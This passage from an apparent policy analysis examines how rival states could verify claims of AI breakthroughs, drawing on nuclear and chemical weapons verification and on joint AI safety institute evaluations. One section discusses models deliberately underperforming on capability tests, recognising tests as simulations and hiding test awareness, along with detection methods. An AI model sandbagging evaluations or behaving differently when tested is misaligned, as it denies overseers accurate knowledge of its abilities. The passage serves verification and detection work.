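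Experts can collect the evidence and interpret most of it. But ruling on compliance also requires deciding how much doubt is acceptable, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a political judgement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a nuclear test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections of suspicious tremors a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismologist.

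### How existing bodies divide the work

| | Collects the data | Interprets it | Rules on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban (CTBTO) | Its own network of sensors | Mainly the member states' experts | The member states |
| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Its inspectors | Its staff and outside laboratories | A council of 41 states |
| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | Its inspectors | Its staff | A board of 35 states |

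The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna serves a 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. It monitors for them with seismometers, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-frequency sound in the air, and filters that catch radioactive particles. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of the 337 planned facilities are running. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

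The network's data centre locates a tremor, estimates its size and passes the data to the member states. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) explains that the states then decide for themselves whether the cause was an earthquake or a bomb. This keeps the organisation out of most political fights, but it also means that two hostile governments can receive the same data and still disagree.

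The OPCW goes further, because it can report which chemical is in a sample. Its procedure allows laboratories in rival countries to contribute to a result that most governments accept.

1. The inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. A poster by the OPCW laboratory explains that the inspected state keeps one, the inspectors use two on site, and five remain for outside analysis.
2. The Director-General chooses the outside laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires at least two.
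3. Each laboratory receives three unidentified containers, as *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* describes. One holds the real sample. The second is a control, to which the OPCW has added a known chemical, and the third is a blank of similar material with nothing added.
4. The OPCW compares the answers. A laboratory that misses the chemical in the control might have missed a weapon too, and one that finds a nerve agent in the blank probably has dirty equipment.

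The duplication protects against false alarms. If each of two laboratories had a 2% chance of reporting an agent that was not there, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so only once in 2,500 samples. The real risk is probably higher, because laboratories that use similar methods can make the same mistake.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in China, Russia and the United States and one in Iran. Many belong to armed forces or defence ministries. To stay on the list, a laboratory must take regular tests and earn at least two A grades and a B in its last three. As of March 2026, four were suspended. The system can tolerate a biased chemist, who would have to cheat without knowing which container held the authentic sample and also match the result of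 an unknown colleague at another laboratory.

A testing body's safeguards can be used to discredit its findings. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said he had confidential results from the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he said they showed a different agent, BZ, which NATO countries had possessed and Russia had not. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) explained that a chemical used to make BZ was in the control sample, and that two laboratories had found it, as they should have. But the OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, to protect the laboratories' identities, so governments had to take much of this explanation on trust.

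### Agreeing on methods before there is a treaty

A neutral body will struggle if the parties start arguing about its methods only after an accusation. Seismologists argued about their own methods for decades before the test-ban treaty, with mixed results.

Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva on July 1, 1958, for what became known as the Conference of Experts. They had to work out whether a monitoring network could detect secret nuclear tests, and they had data from only one underground explosion, a small American test called Rainier. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, announced that instruments had detected Rainier from no more than 400 kilometres away. After an outcry from scientists, it changed the figure to 3,700.

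The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. American physicists calculated that catching 90% of explosions of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170, which would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet experts expected to number about 20 a year and the Americans about 100.

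The experts finished in seven weeks, and the next day President Eisenhower offered to negotiate on the basis of their report. But the experts had not settled who could order an inspection. The West wanted an inspection for every unexplained event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. Then new American tests suggested that earthquakes of any given size were 10 to 15 times as common as the experts had thought. On that estimate, the number of unexplained events a year would have risen from 100 to at least 1,000. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

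The conference had quickly reached an agreement based on very little data and had no way to revise its conclusions when better data came in. The Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in August 1976, avoided that mistake by continuing to meet for 20 years. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) credits the idea to two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, who had concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. The members came from both sides of the Cold War. Their mandate was to design a monitoring system by choosing stations, ways to send data and centres to process it, not to decide whether anyone should sign a treaty.

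They also tested their designs. In 1984 stations around the world exchanged basic measurements, and a second test in 1991 added full recordings. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. A third test began in January 1995 and eventually involved more than 50 countries. Most of the data came from natural earthquakes, so a good result did not embarrass any government. The group last met in August 1996, a month before countries began to sign the treaty. Its prototype data centre in Arlington became the model for the one in Vienna.

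It is hard to know how much the group hastened the treaty, since the Cold War also ended in those years. But because of the group's work, the monitoring system was largely ready when governments wanted it. Daley suggests something similar for AI, but in short cycles that could start with national or unofficial exercises, because two decades would be too long to wait. If AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, they would change 10 to 40 times in 20 years.

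### The Kara Sea, 1997

On August 16, 1997, instruments in northern Europe recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. The prototype data centre published an automatic location estimate about an hour later. The nearest station in the network, in northern Norway, was down for repairs.

Cerniello's *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site* reports that on August 28 a Pentagon spokesman said the event had "explosive characteristics". Russia called it an ordinary earthquake. Before the US government had reached a conclusion, Senator Jon Kyl asked when it would get serious about Russian violations.

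Seismologists answered the most important question much sooner than the government did. NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) reports that this Norwegian institute and a Russian centre on the Kola Peninsula independently placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site. The CIA did not announce until November 4, 80 days after the tremor, that an outside panel had concluded it was "not nuclear". The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

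The specialists also disagreed about how much the recordings proved. Richards and Kim were sure it was an earthquake. They cited the location (where the sea is about 400 metres deep), the relative strength of two types of seismic wave, and a smaller tremor four hours later that looked like an aftershock. NORSAR also found the smaller tremor, but it considered the wave comparison inconclusive and said only that the location suggested an earthquake. This dispute mattered little for Russia, because the location had already made a nuclear test very unlikely.

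The data centre was not entirely independent. It was in Virginia, and Richards and Kim report that the Pentagon withdrew permission for the centre's director to present the data to a symposium that September. A neutral body needs a right to publish that its host cannot take away. The restriction did little damage because the world had more than 10,000 seismographs, and outside scientists could check the claim with other stations. An AI inspectorate would have no such backup if B held the only copies of its own research logs.

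### Lop Nur, 2020

The other dispute is more recent, and neutral data has not settled it. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He also said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that this was the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

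The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". It added that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said on February 17 that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, China's main test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

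The CTBTO then said in a second statement that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tonnes, and that "with this data alone, it is not possible to assess the cause". NORSAR found a signal that could fit an explosion but said that earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one station records them well. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test, although a state that had muffled the tremor would presumably have hidden its preparations too.

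The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the CTBTO's network (Connecticut Public, 2026), so the United States was using neutral data and disputing only what it meant. The data rules out some possibilities, such as a large test without decoupling. But decoupling in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a 2012 US National Academies report that Liang cites, so a 400-tonne test would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes.

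The CTBTO's two statements are consistent, but a reader of the first might have taken it to clear China. A finding of "nothing detected" means little unless the reader knows how large an event the instruments could have missed, so the CTBTO was right to give the 500-tonne limit both times. An AI body would need to measure similar limits for its own methods, using cases where it already knew the answer. Seismologists do this with deliberate explosions. NORSAR recommended a small one in the Kara Sea after the 1997 dispute, and the United States set off chemical explosives underground in September 2026 to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

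The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force. Neither the United States, which made the accusation, nor China, which was accused, has ratified it, so both have helped to block inspections that might have settled the matter.

### Does an AI agreement need neutral inspectors?

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden brought together about 60 people to study its database of arms control agreements, which covers 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. The counts below come from *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, and the multilateral counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

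| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

Institutions also run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for checking a challenge, but only 21% of all mechanisms. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) concludes that a multilateral AI treaty would need a purpose-built inspectorate. Hundreds of states cannot easily organise inspections of one another, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Using the same database, Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, and building an international inspectorate over the longer term.

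These numbers are not enough to choose between the two plans. They show what negotiators wrote into treaties, so an institution's right to inspect counts the same whether or not anyone has used it. The 99 mechanisms also come from only about 30 agreements, so a few detailed treaties could account for much of the pattern. Slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms rely on the parties' own inspectors.

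Some evidence suggests that rivals do better by inspecting each other. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. The top three were all between Washington and Moscow: START I with 59, New START with 57 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with 54. Under the last of these, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, but it is plausible that, as they argue, each side could demand strict terms because it had something equally valuable to offer in return.

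If a restraint agreement had only two members, both with advanced laboratories and their own inspectors, a neutral inspectorate would be useful but probably not essential. It would matter much more if other governments had to act on the result, for instance by cutting off chip supplies, because they would have little reason to believe either side's inspectors. It would also help members that could not afford inspections of their own. The agreement in the invented case might start with mutual inspections and a small neutral group to check the analysis.

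### Who could do it for AI

No existing institution has both the skills and the access to test claims of AI breakthroughs. Four candidates, three of them still ideas, differ mainly in who would control them and whether they could get into a laboratory.

| Candidate | Mandate | Members | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new treaty agency | Monitoring and inspection | Many states | As strong as the treaty makes it |
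| A joint secretariat | Checking records of chip use | The rival states | Records as routine, and visits after a warning sign |
| The UN scientific panel on AI | Assessing published research | 40 independent experts | None to laboratories |
| Private evaluators in a neutral state | Whatever a contract specifies | Staff of a company or charity | Whatever the laboratory allows |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose the first of these. Their agency would be organised like the OPCW and use methods like the CTBTO's. It would constantly monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and its inspectors would follow up on anything odd. They would not give the work to the IAEA. Their plan is the most complete, but it would need a treaty, a budget and several years.

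Daley's joint secretariat is narrower. The rivals would govern it together, and it would compare tamper-evident records of chip use with inventories. It could start sooner because fewer states would have to agree. But either government could probably block its work during a crisis, so its rules would need to let staff publish measurements without a vote.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025 to summarise research on the risks and benefits of non-military AI. The panel could help define terms such as "self-improving AI" before a dispute, much as the Group of Scientific Experts did for seismology. To investigate B, it would need new powers and probably different people.

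Private evaluators already have the relevant experience. The closest precedent is METR's assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic invited METR. Moving such a group to a country like Switzerland would reduce the accuser's influence over it but wouldn't give it any right to enter B. The group would also need legal protection, because B's police could seize a private evaluator's laptop, whereas OPCW inspectors have diplomatic immunity for themselves and their papers. Government testing institutes, which already cooperate through an international network, could also supply skilled people, but each institute answers to a government.

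### Finding experts whom both sides accept

Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI laboratories may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They add that the OPCW loses experienced staff because it makes them leave after seven years.

Thirty engineers paid $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, about a third of the OPCW's budget. That is a lot for an arms control agency but very little compared with the cost of 100,000 chips, so the obstacle is mostly governments' reluctance to pay international staff so much. A cheaper option is a reserve list of people who keep their jobs and join an inspection when needed, but many of them would work for the accused laboratory or one of its competitors.

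In AI, the chemical weapons rule against inspectors from the accusing or accused state would exclude many of the best-qualified people and still miss some of the worst conflicts of interest. For example, it would allow a Canadian who spent five years at B's laboratory and still owns shares in it to serve as an inspector. An AI agreement would need rules on inspectors' employers and investments as well as their nationality.

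Another rule from chemical weapons inspections would work well for AI. A state may reject any proposed inspector in advance without giving a reason, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team once it learns of the inspection. States therefore have to object before a dispute begins, when they are less likely to be stalling.

Some conflicts of interest will remain, but pairing experts from opposite sides can make them less harmful. The Norwegian and Russian seismologists were more convincing together in 1997 than either group would have been alone. The CIA's panel that autumn included a former deputy director of the agency and a vice president of an American nuclear weapons laboratory. These members were not neutral, but their American ties made the panel's finding easier to believe because it cleared Russia of a nuclear test. In the invented case, a former employee of B's laboratory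 and a former employee of a laboratory in A could read the same records separately and report where they agree.

### Measuring State B

A technical body could test two of the three rewritten statements mainly by measurement. It could count the chips that agents' jobs used and check whether agents have permission to start training the next model. The other statement, that more than half of the computing time went to experiments no person chose, needs interpretation because a logged approval may not reflect a real choice.

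The body could use blind controls, as the OPCW does. It would mix B's records with those of a cooperative laboratory, for which it already knew who had chosen each experiment, then remove the names and give the mixture to two teams. If a team misjudged too many of the known cases, its judgments of B's records would not count. An expert might recognise a laboratory from its style of work, but the error rate would still be informative.

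Suppose the teams examine 400 of B's jobs, sampled in proportion to computing time. They find that no person chose the experiment in 45% of them, a person did in 40%, and the records are unclear for 15%. The true share without a human choice could be anywhere from 45% to 60%, before allowing for a sampling error of about five percentage points. A would say B had crossed the 50% line, and B would deny it. The technical body should publish all three percentages and its error rate on the known cases. The member states should decide whether an unclear record counts against B, preferably when they write the agreement.

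## Joint evaluation by the AI safety institute network

Logs can show what State B's agents did, but finding out what the model can do requires testing it. Governments already have some practice with joint evaluations, which are tests that institutes from several countries design, run or check together. The main network for this has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

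The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member. The network has no inspectors and cannot demand a model from anyone, so its work is mainly evidence of how well institutes from different countries can agree on a measurement.

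### Same model, different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer, Meta, lets other people download the weights. The scores come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
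|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The maths gap was mostly a mistake. The institutes swapped code and transcripts and found that they had extracted answers from the model's text differently and set different limits on how long it could reason. Fixing these differences raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points.

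The gap in reading scores came from differences in the instructions given to the model, not from a bug. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the British and Singaporeans gave it basic ones. The American score is probably closer to the model's best, and the British score to what a casual user would get. Both are legitimate measurements, but in a dispute each side could choose the one that suited it.

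### Two larger exercises

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). Singapore ran all the tests, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese ones on their own systems. In every language, the models' safeguards performed within about 10% to 15% of their level in English.

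An AI model graded the answers, and its grades looked fairly consistent across languages until native speakers checked them against the answers and found errors, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The UK also ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this time the members had agreed on the instructions and software beforehand, which made the results quicker to review.

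The third exercise, in July 2025, is the most relevant to State A's claim because it tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests. In the first, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some of the tasks asked for help with fraud or could lead an agent to leak private information. The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. The two AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks.

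In the second set, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 easier ones. They varied one setting at a time and found that the choice of puzzles mattered far more than anything else they changed. Doubling the token allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

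The United States did not take part in the third exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later exercise published by the whole network. In June 2026, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes published a smaller one, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which tested whether agents leak sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

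None of these exercises measured whether AI can do AI research, and none involved a government with something to hide. The exercises do show that institutes can find and resolve a disagreement when they share their logs.

### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed principles and open questions, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They agreed that testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. They had not settled how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities, what to prioritise when time is short, or how to test a whole AI system instead of a model alone. The last question matters here because State A's complaint is about thousands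 of agents with tools and chips, which may be much more capable than a single model answering questions.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that a computer can grade, from choosing questions to finding bugs. It does not cover agents, the interpretation of results or tests of how a model tends to behave, and settling a dispute over a claimed breakthrough would probably require guidance on all three. Guidance on agents is due next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

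### American tests of Chinese models

The network's American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has come closest so far to testing a rival's breakthrough. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested several leading Chinese models. It did not need China's permission because the developers had published the weights.

The first evaluation, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, at most 24 days after its release on November 6.

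CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. DeepSeek's own report rated the model more highly. V4 was roughly level with the American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but it trailed them on other benchmarks in CAISI's set. CAISI had committed to its set in advance, which is good evidence that it did not pick the tests after seeing the scores, but it could still have chosen a set that happened to favour American models.

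CAISI compares models over time by combining many tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, if one model solves half of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1). The scale is useful for spotting a sudden jump, but each estimate is only as good as the tests behind it. For a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, CAISI estimated hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and warned of a wider margin of error. If each task is pass or fail and a model passes half of them, 41 tasks give a 95% interval of about 15 percentage points either way.

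Government testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. These results are quite informative about the gap between released models, but they don't cover a model that a Chinese company has kept for internal use, which is the subject of State A's accusation.

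CAISI is also awkwardly placed to judge China, its country's main competitor. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). A Chinese official would have an easy reason to dismiss an American finding that a Chinese model is behind, even if the finding were correct.

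### Testing before release

Testers need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed or unreleased model. By November 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, treated this as one of the first real signs of collaboration, but noted that Britain seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to hand over their models. The American approach is voluntary too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that companies do not have to join the framework the White House completed in August 2026 for testing advanced models' hacking abilities.

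The most limited form of access lets testers send prompts to a model and read its replies. Broader access might also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse some tasks, or let testers examine its internal workings. Adan and colleagues cite a standard under which outside testers should at minimum be able to ask the model anything, with enough time and computing power to investigate unexpected results. Testers who can only send prompts don't control the computer running the model, so they have to trust the developer about which model is replying.

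A friendly developer has reasons to cooperate with testers, such as learning about faults before its customers do. But State B would be under suspicion, and a successful test could be disastrous for it. Joint evaluation can settle a breakthrough claim only if several conditions hold that testers have not had to worry about much when working with friendly developers.

### Getting the right model

With open weights, testers can be confident that they have the model the developer released. In the invented case, however, B could hand over last year's model and withhold the one that runs its laboratory.

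A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, can show that nobody has swapped the file since the handover, but not that B handed over the right file. To check that, the testers would need the laboratory's logs. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so testers could take text that the agents wrote during the disputed six weeks and calculate how probable it is under the model that B supplied. If a different model wrote the text, it should usually be less probable. Small differences add up over millions of tokens, so this could be a powerful check, although none of the network's exercises has tried it. B could defeat it by supplying logs from an older model and withholding the rest, so the check works best if the agency already holds copies of the logs.

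A model with the right weights can still perform badly if it is run incorrectly. For example, companies often save money by storing weights at lower precision, which can reduce the model's abilities. The network's guidance recommends comparing early scores with the developer's published ones and investigating any large difference. But an unreleased model may have no published scores, and B would have no reason to supply high ones.

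### Bringing out its full ability

To find out the best a model can do, testers try different instructions, give the model better tools and let it reason for longer. They call this elicitation. In the 2024 reading test, the American and British scores for the same model differed by 9.4 points, which illustrates how much elicitation can matter.

Some evidence also suggests that the problem is manageable. In the 2025 hacking tests, changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on the success rate, and the agents usually found another way to run their code. But Seah and colleagues tested only two models, and they warn that more capable ones might benefit from larger token budgets. A model that uses unusually many tokens could run out before finishing a task it could otherwise complete.

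Ordinary faults in a test may matter as much as clever instructions. The instructions for one hacking puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. On the easier set of puzzles, a keyword search found signs of technical trouble in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The agents could still have solved those puzzles by other means, so the faults didn't necessarily cause all the failures. But because such faults occur, a low score is weak evidence until somebody has read the transcripts.

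Testers can also overestimate what a model can do. If they repeatedly adjust their instructions on the same questions, the score may rise only because the instructions fit those questions. The network recommends tuning the instructions on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting results only on questions the testers have not looked at.

### Underperforming on purpose

B might also train a model to fail tests of AI research, or the model might fail them deliberately without B's knowledge, for instance if its training had rewarded behaviour that keeps it in use. Either way, the model would have to distinguish a test from real work. In the 2025 agent tests, the English transcripts alone contained at least seven cases in which an agent wrote about the task as a simulation. One agent invented a false identity and filled in a government form, then added that people should use "such simulations"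 responsibly. These comments are evidence that models can recognise a test, but not that they failed deliberately.

A model that does not mention being tested may still have recognized the test, because it need not write down everything that affects its answer. The network's guidance describes measuring unspoken test awareness as an open area of research.

The best protection is probably to compare the test results with the model's real work. If the logs show that B's model designed a hundred successful experiments in a week, but it cannot design one for the inspectors, either the test is broken or somebody has tampered with the model. Testers who hold the weights could also train the model briefly on similar tasks, since an ability the model already has may come back faster than a new one would develop. B might reasonably object to foreigners retraining its model, but it could watch them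 and delete the copy afterwards.

All this makes a pass much more informative than a failure. Suppose the testers think there is a 50% chance that B's model can direct research. A capable model would pass only 70% of the time, because it sometimes underperforms or the testers make mistakes, and an incapable one would pass 2% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is capable rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.01), or 97%. After a failure, it falls only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.49), or 23%. These numbers are invented, but a state that fears being left behind may well think 23% is too high to ignore.

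### Testing research, not exams

The network's tests have covered school maths, reading, languages, fraud and hacking. Tests of AI research exist outside the network, and the most relevant to A's allegation is TasteVal, which scores a model's choice of experiments. Government institutes could adapt such tasks fairly easily, but the results would only show what B's model can do, not who chose the experiments during the disputed six weeks.

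A low score has some value despite the risk of deliberate failure. If B's model did no better than models already on sale, and the logs matched that result, A would have less reason to think B had found something new. A would still have to consider whether thousands of copies working together could do more than one copy alone.

### Whether a rival would believe it

The 2024 maths test is the most encouraging precedent because the institutes were able to explain a large disagreement by looking at each other's code. Two rivals could do the same without trusting each other if both had the full transcripts. It would also help to choose the benchmarks in advance, as CAISI does.

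Shared authorship is not enough on its own, so at least one institute that A trusts and one that B trusts should each run the model. If a rival's experts have only translated the questions, they cannot tell their government from their own experience that the answers are genuine. Adan and colleagues examined the role of every institute in the three network exercises and found that the institutes that led them also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them, although both translated questions and graded answers. Kenya also wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent tests, which Singapore ran.

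The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets similar conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators should control what they publish, take no payment that depends on their findings and be free to report where they disagree. The last condition would be especially useful when rivals evaluate a model jointly. If two teams publish scores of 60% and 70% with their reasons, readers learn more than they would from an agreed figure of 65%.

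### How China could take part

A dispute would quite likely involve China, so a testing system without it would be of limited use. China's nearest equivalent to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025 and links existing universities and research bodies. It could supply testers, although other governments might question how freely those testers could publish unfavorable results about a Chinese company, and China could raise the same concern about CAISI.

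China could join the network, but that seems unlikely soon, given the American member's stated purpose there. A neutral host may be easier to arrange. Singapore is the obvious candidate, because it has helped to lead all three exercises, runs its own testing software and has experience of testing in Mandarin. But Singapore is a member of the network, so China might want its own staff present during the tests and a second set of results produced on its own computers.

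Parallel testing needs the least trust, because nobody would have to reveal a secret model or admit a foreign inspector. American and Chinese testers could take two open-weight models, one from each country, and agree on the tasks, instructions and token limits. Each side would run both models at home, publish its transcripts, and then work with the other to explain any gap of more than a few points between their results, as the three institutes did in 2024. CAISI has already tested Chinese models on its own, so the new parts would be a shared method and Chinese tests of an American model. This would also fit the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected from the US-China dialogue.

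Parallel testing of public models would show how much two honest teams' results can differ. Without that figure, neither side in a later dispute could tell whether a gap between results was suspicious. Such testing could not, however, settle an accusation about a secret model.

### Ten days with State B's model

Suppose A and B have practised in this way and have 40 sealed research tasks ready, with results from human experts for comparison. The tasks need to be prepared well in advance. TasteVal used 24 experts for eight tasks, so 40 tasks would take 120 experts at the same rate. A third state hosts the test, and A and B each appoint a team.

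| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | B supplies every model that its agents used in the six weeks, and the host records a fingerprint of each |
| 2 | Both teams check the models against the logs and run a few simple tasks to find faults |
| 3–4 | The teams separately improve their instructions, tools and token limits on practice tasks |
| 5–7 | Each team runs the 40 sealed tasks twice on the model that did most of the work |
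| 8–9 | The teams read the transcripts and repeat any run that a technical fault spoiled |
| 10 | The teams exchange logs, look for the causes of any large gap and publish both scores |

B would have enough computing power for the evaluation. If each run uses 40 chip-hours for its experiments, as in TasteVal, the 160 main runs need 6,400 chip-hours, which B's 100,000 chips could supply in under four minutes. Running the model itself would take more. Each run might still last 40 hours on one chip, so the evaluation's length depends on how many runs the teams can do in parallel and how fast people can read the transcripts.

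Ten days is optimistic. CAISI had up to 24 days for a model that anyone could download, and METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, although it was answering a broader question. The timetable also assumes that B hands over its models on the first day. If B takes a week to negotiate, the test could still finish within three weeks, but A might have started racing by then.

The parties should decide beforehand how they will respond to each result. With 40 tasks, the margin of error is again about 15 points, so a model that matched the experts on 70% of them would probably have a true rate between 55% and 85%. A could fairly treat that as evidence that B's agents can direct research, and the inspectors should then go straight to the settings that control who can start a training run. If the model matched the experts on only 20%, A should ask whether B's logs contain any work that this model could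 not have done.

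## Inspecting an AI laboratory at short notice

The records and models that could settle State A's claim are inside State B's laboratory, and A cannot access them without B's help. Four proposals would put outsiders inside AI laboratories. They differ mainly in what triggers an inspection and whether the inspectors are already there when someone makes an accusation.

### A draft treaty with a 24-hour deadline

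The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI worldwide, has drafted a treaty that includes challenge inspections. Under Article X of the draft, any member can ask the treaty's agency to inspect a suspected site. The agency's own analysts, who collect tips from governments and individuals, can also bring a case to its Executive Council. If a majority of the council approves, the country concerned must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The chemical weapons treaty allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors land.

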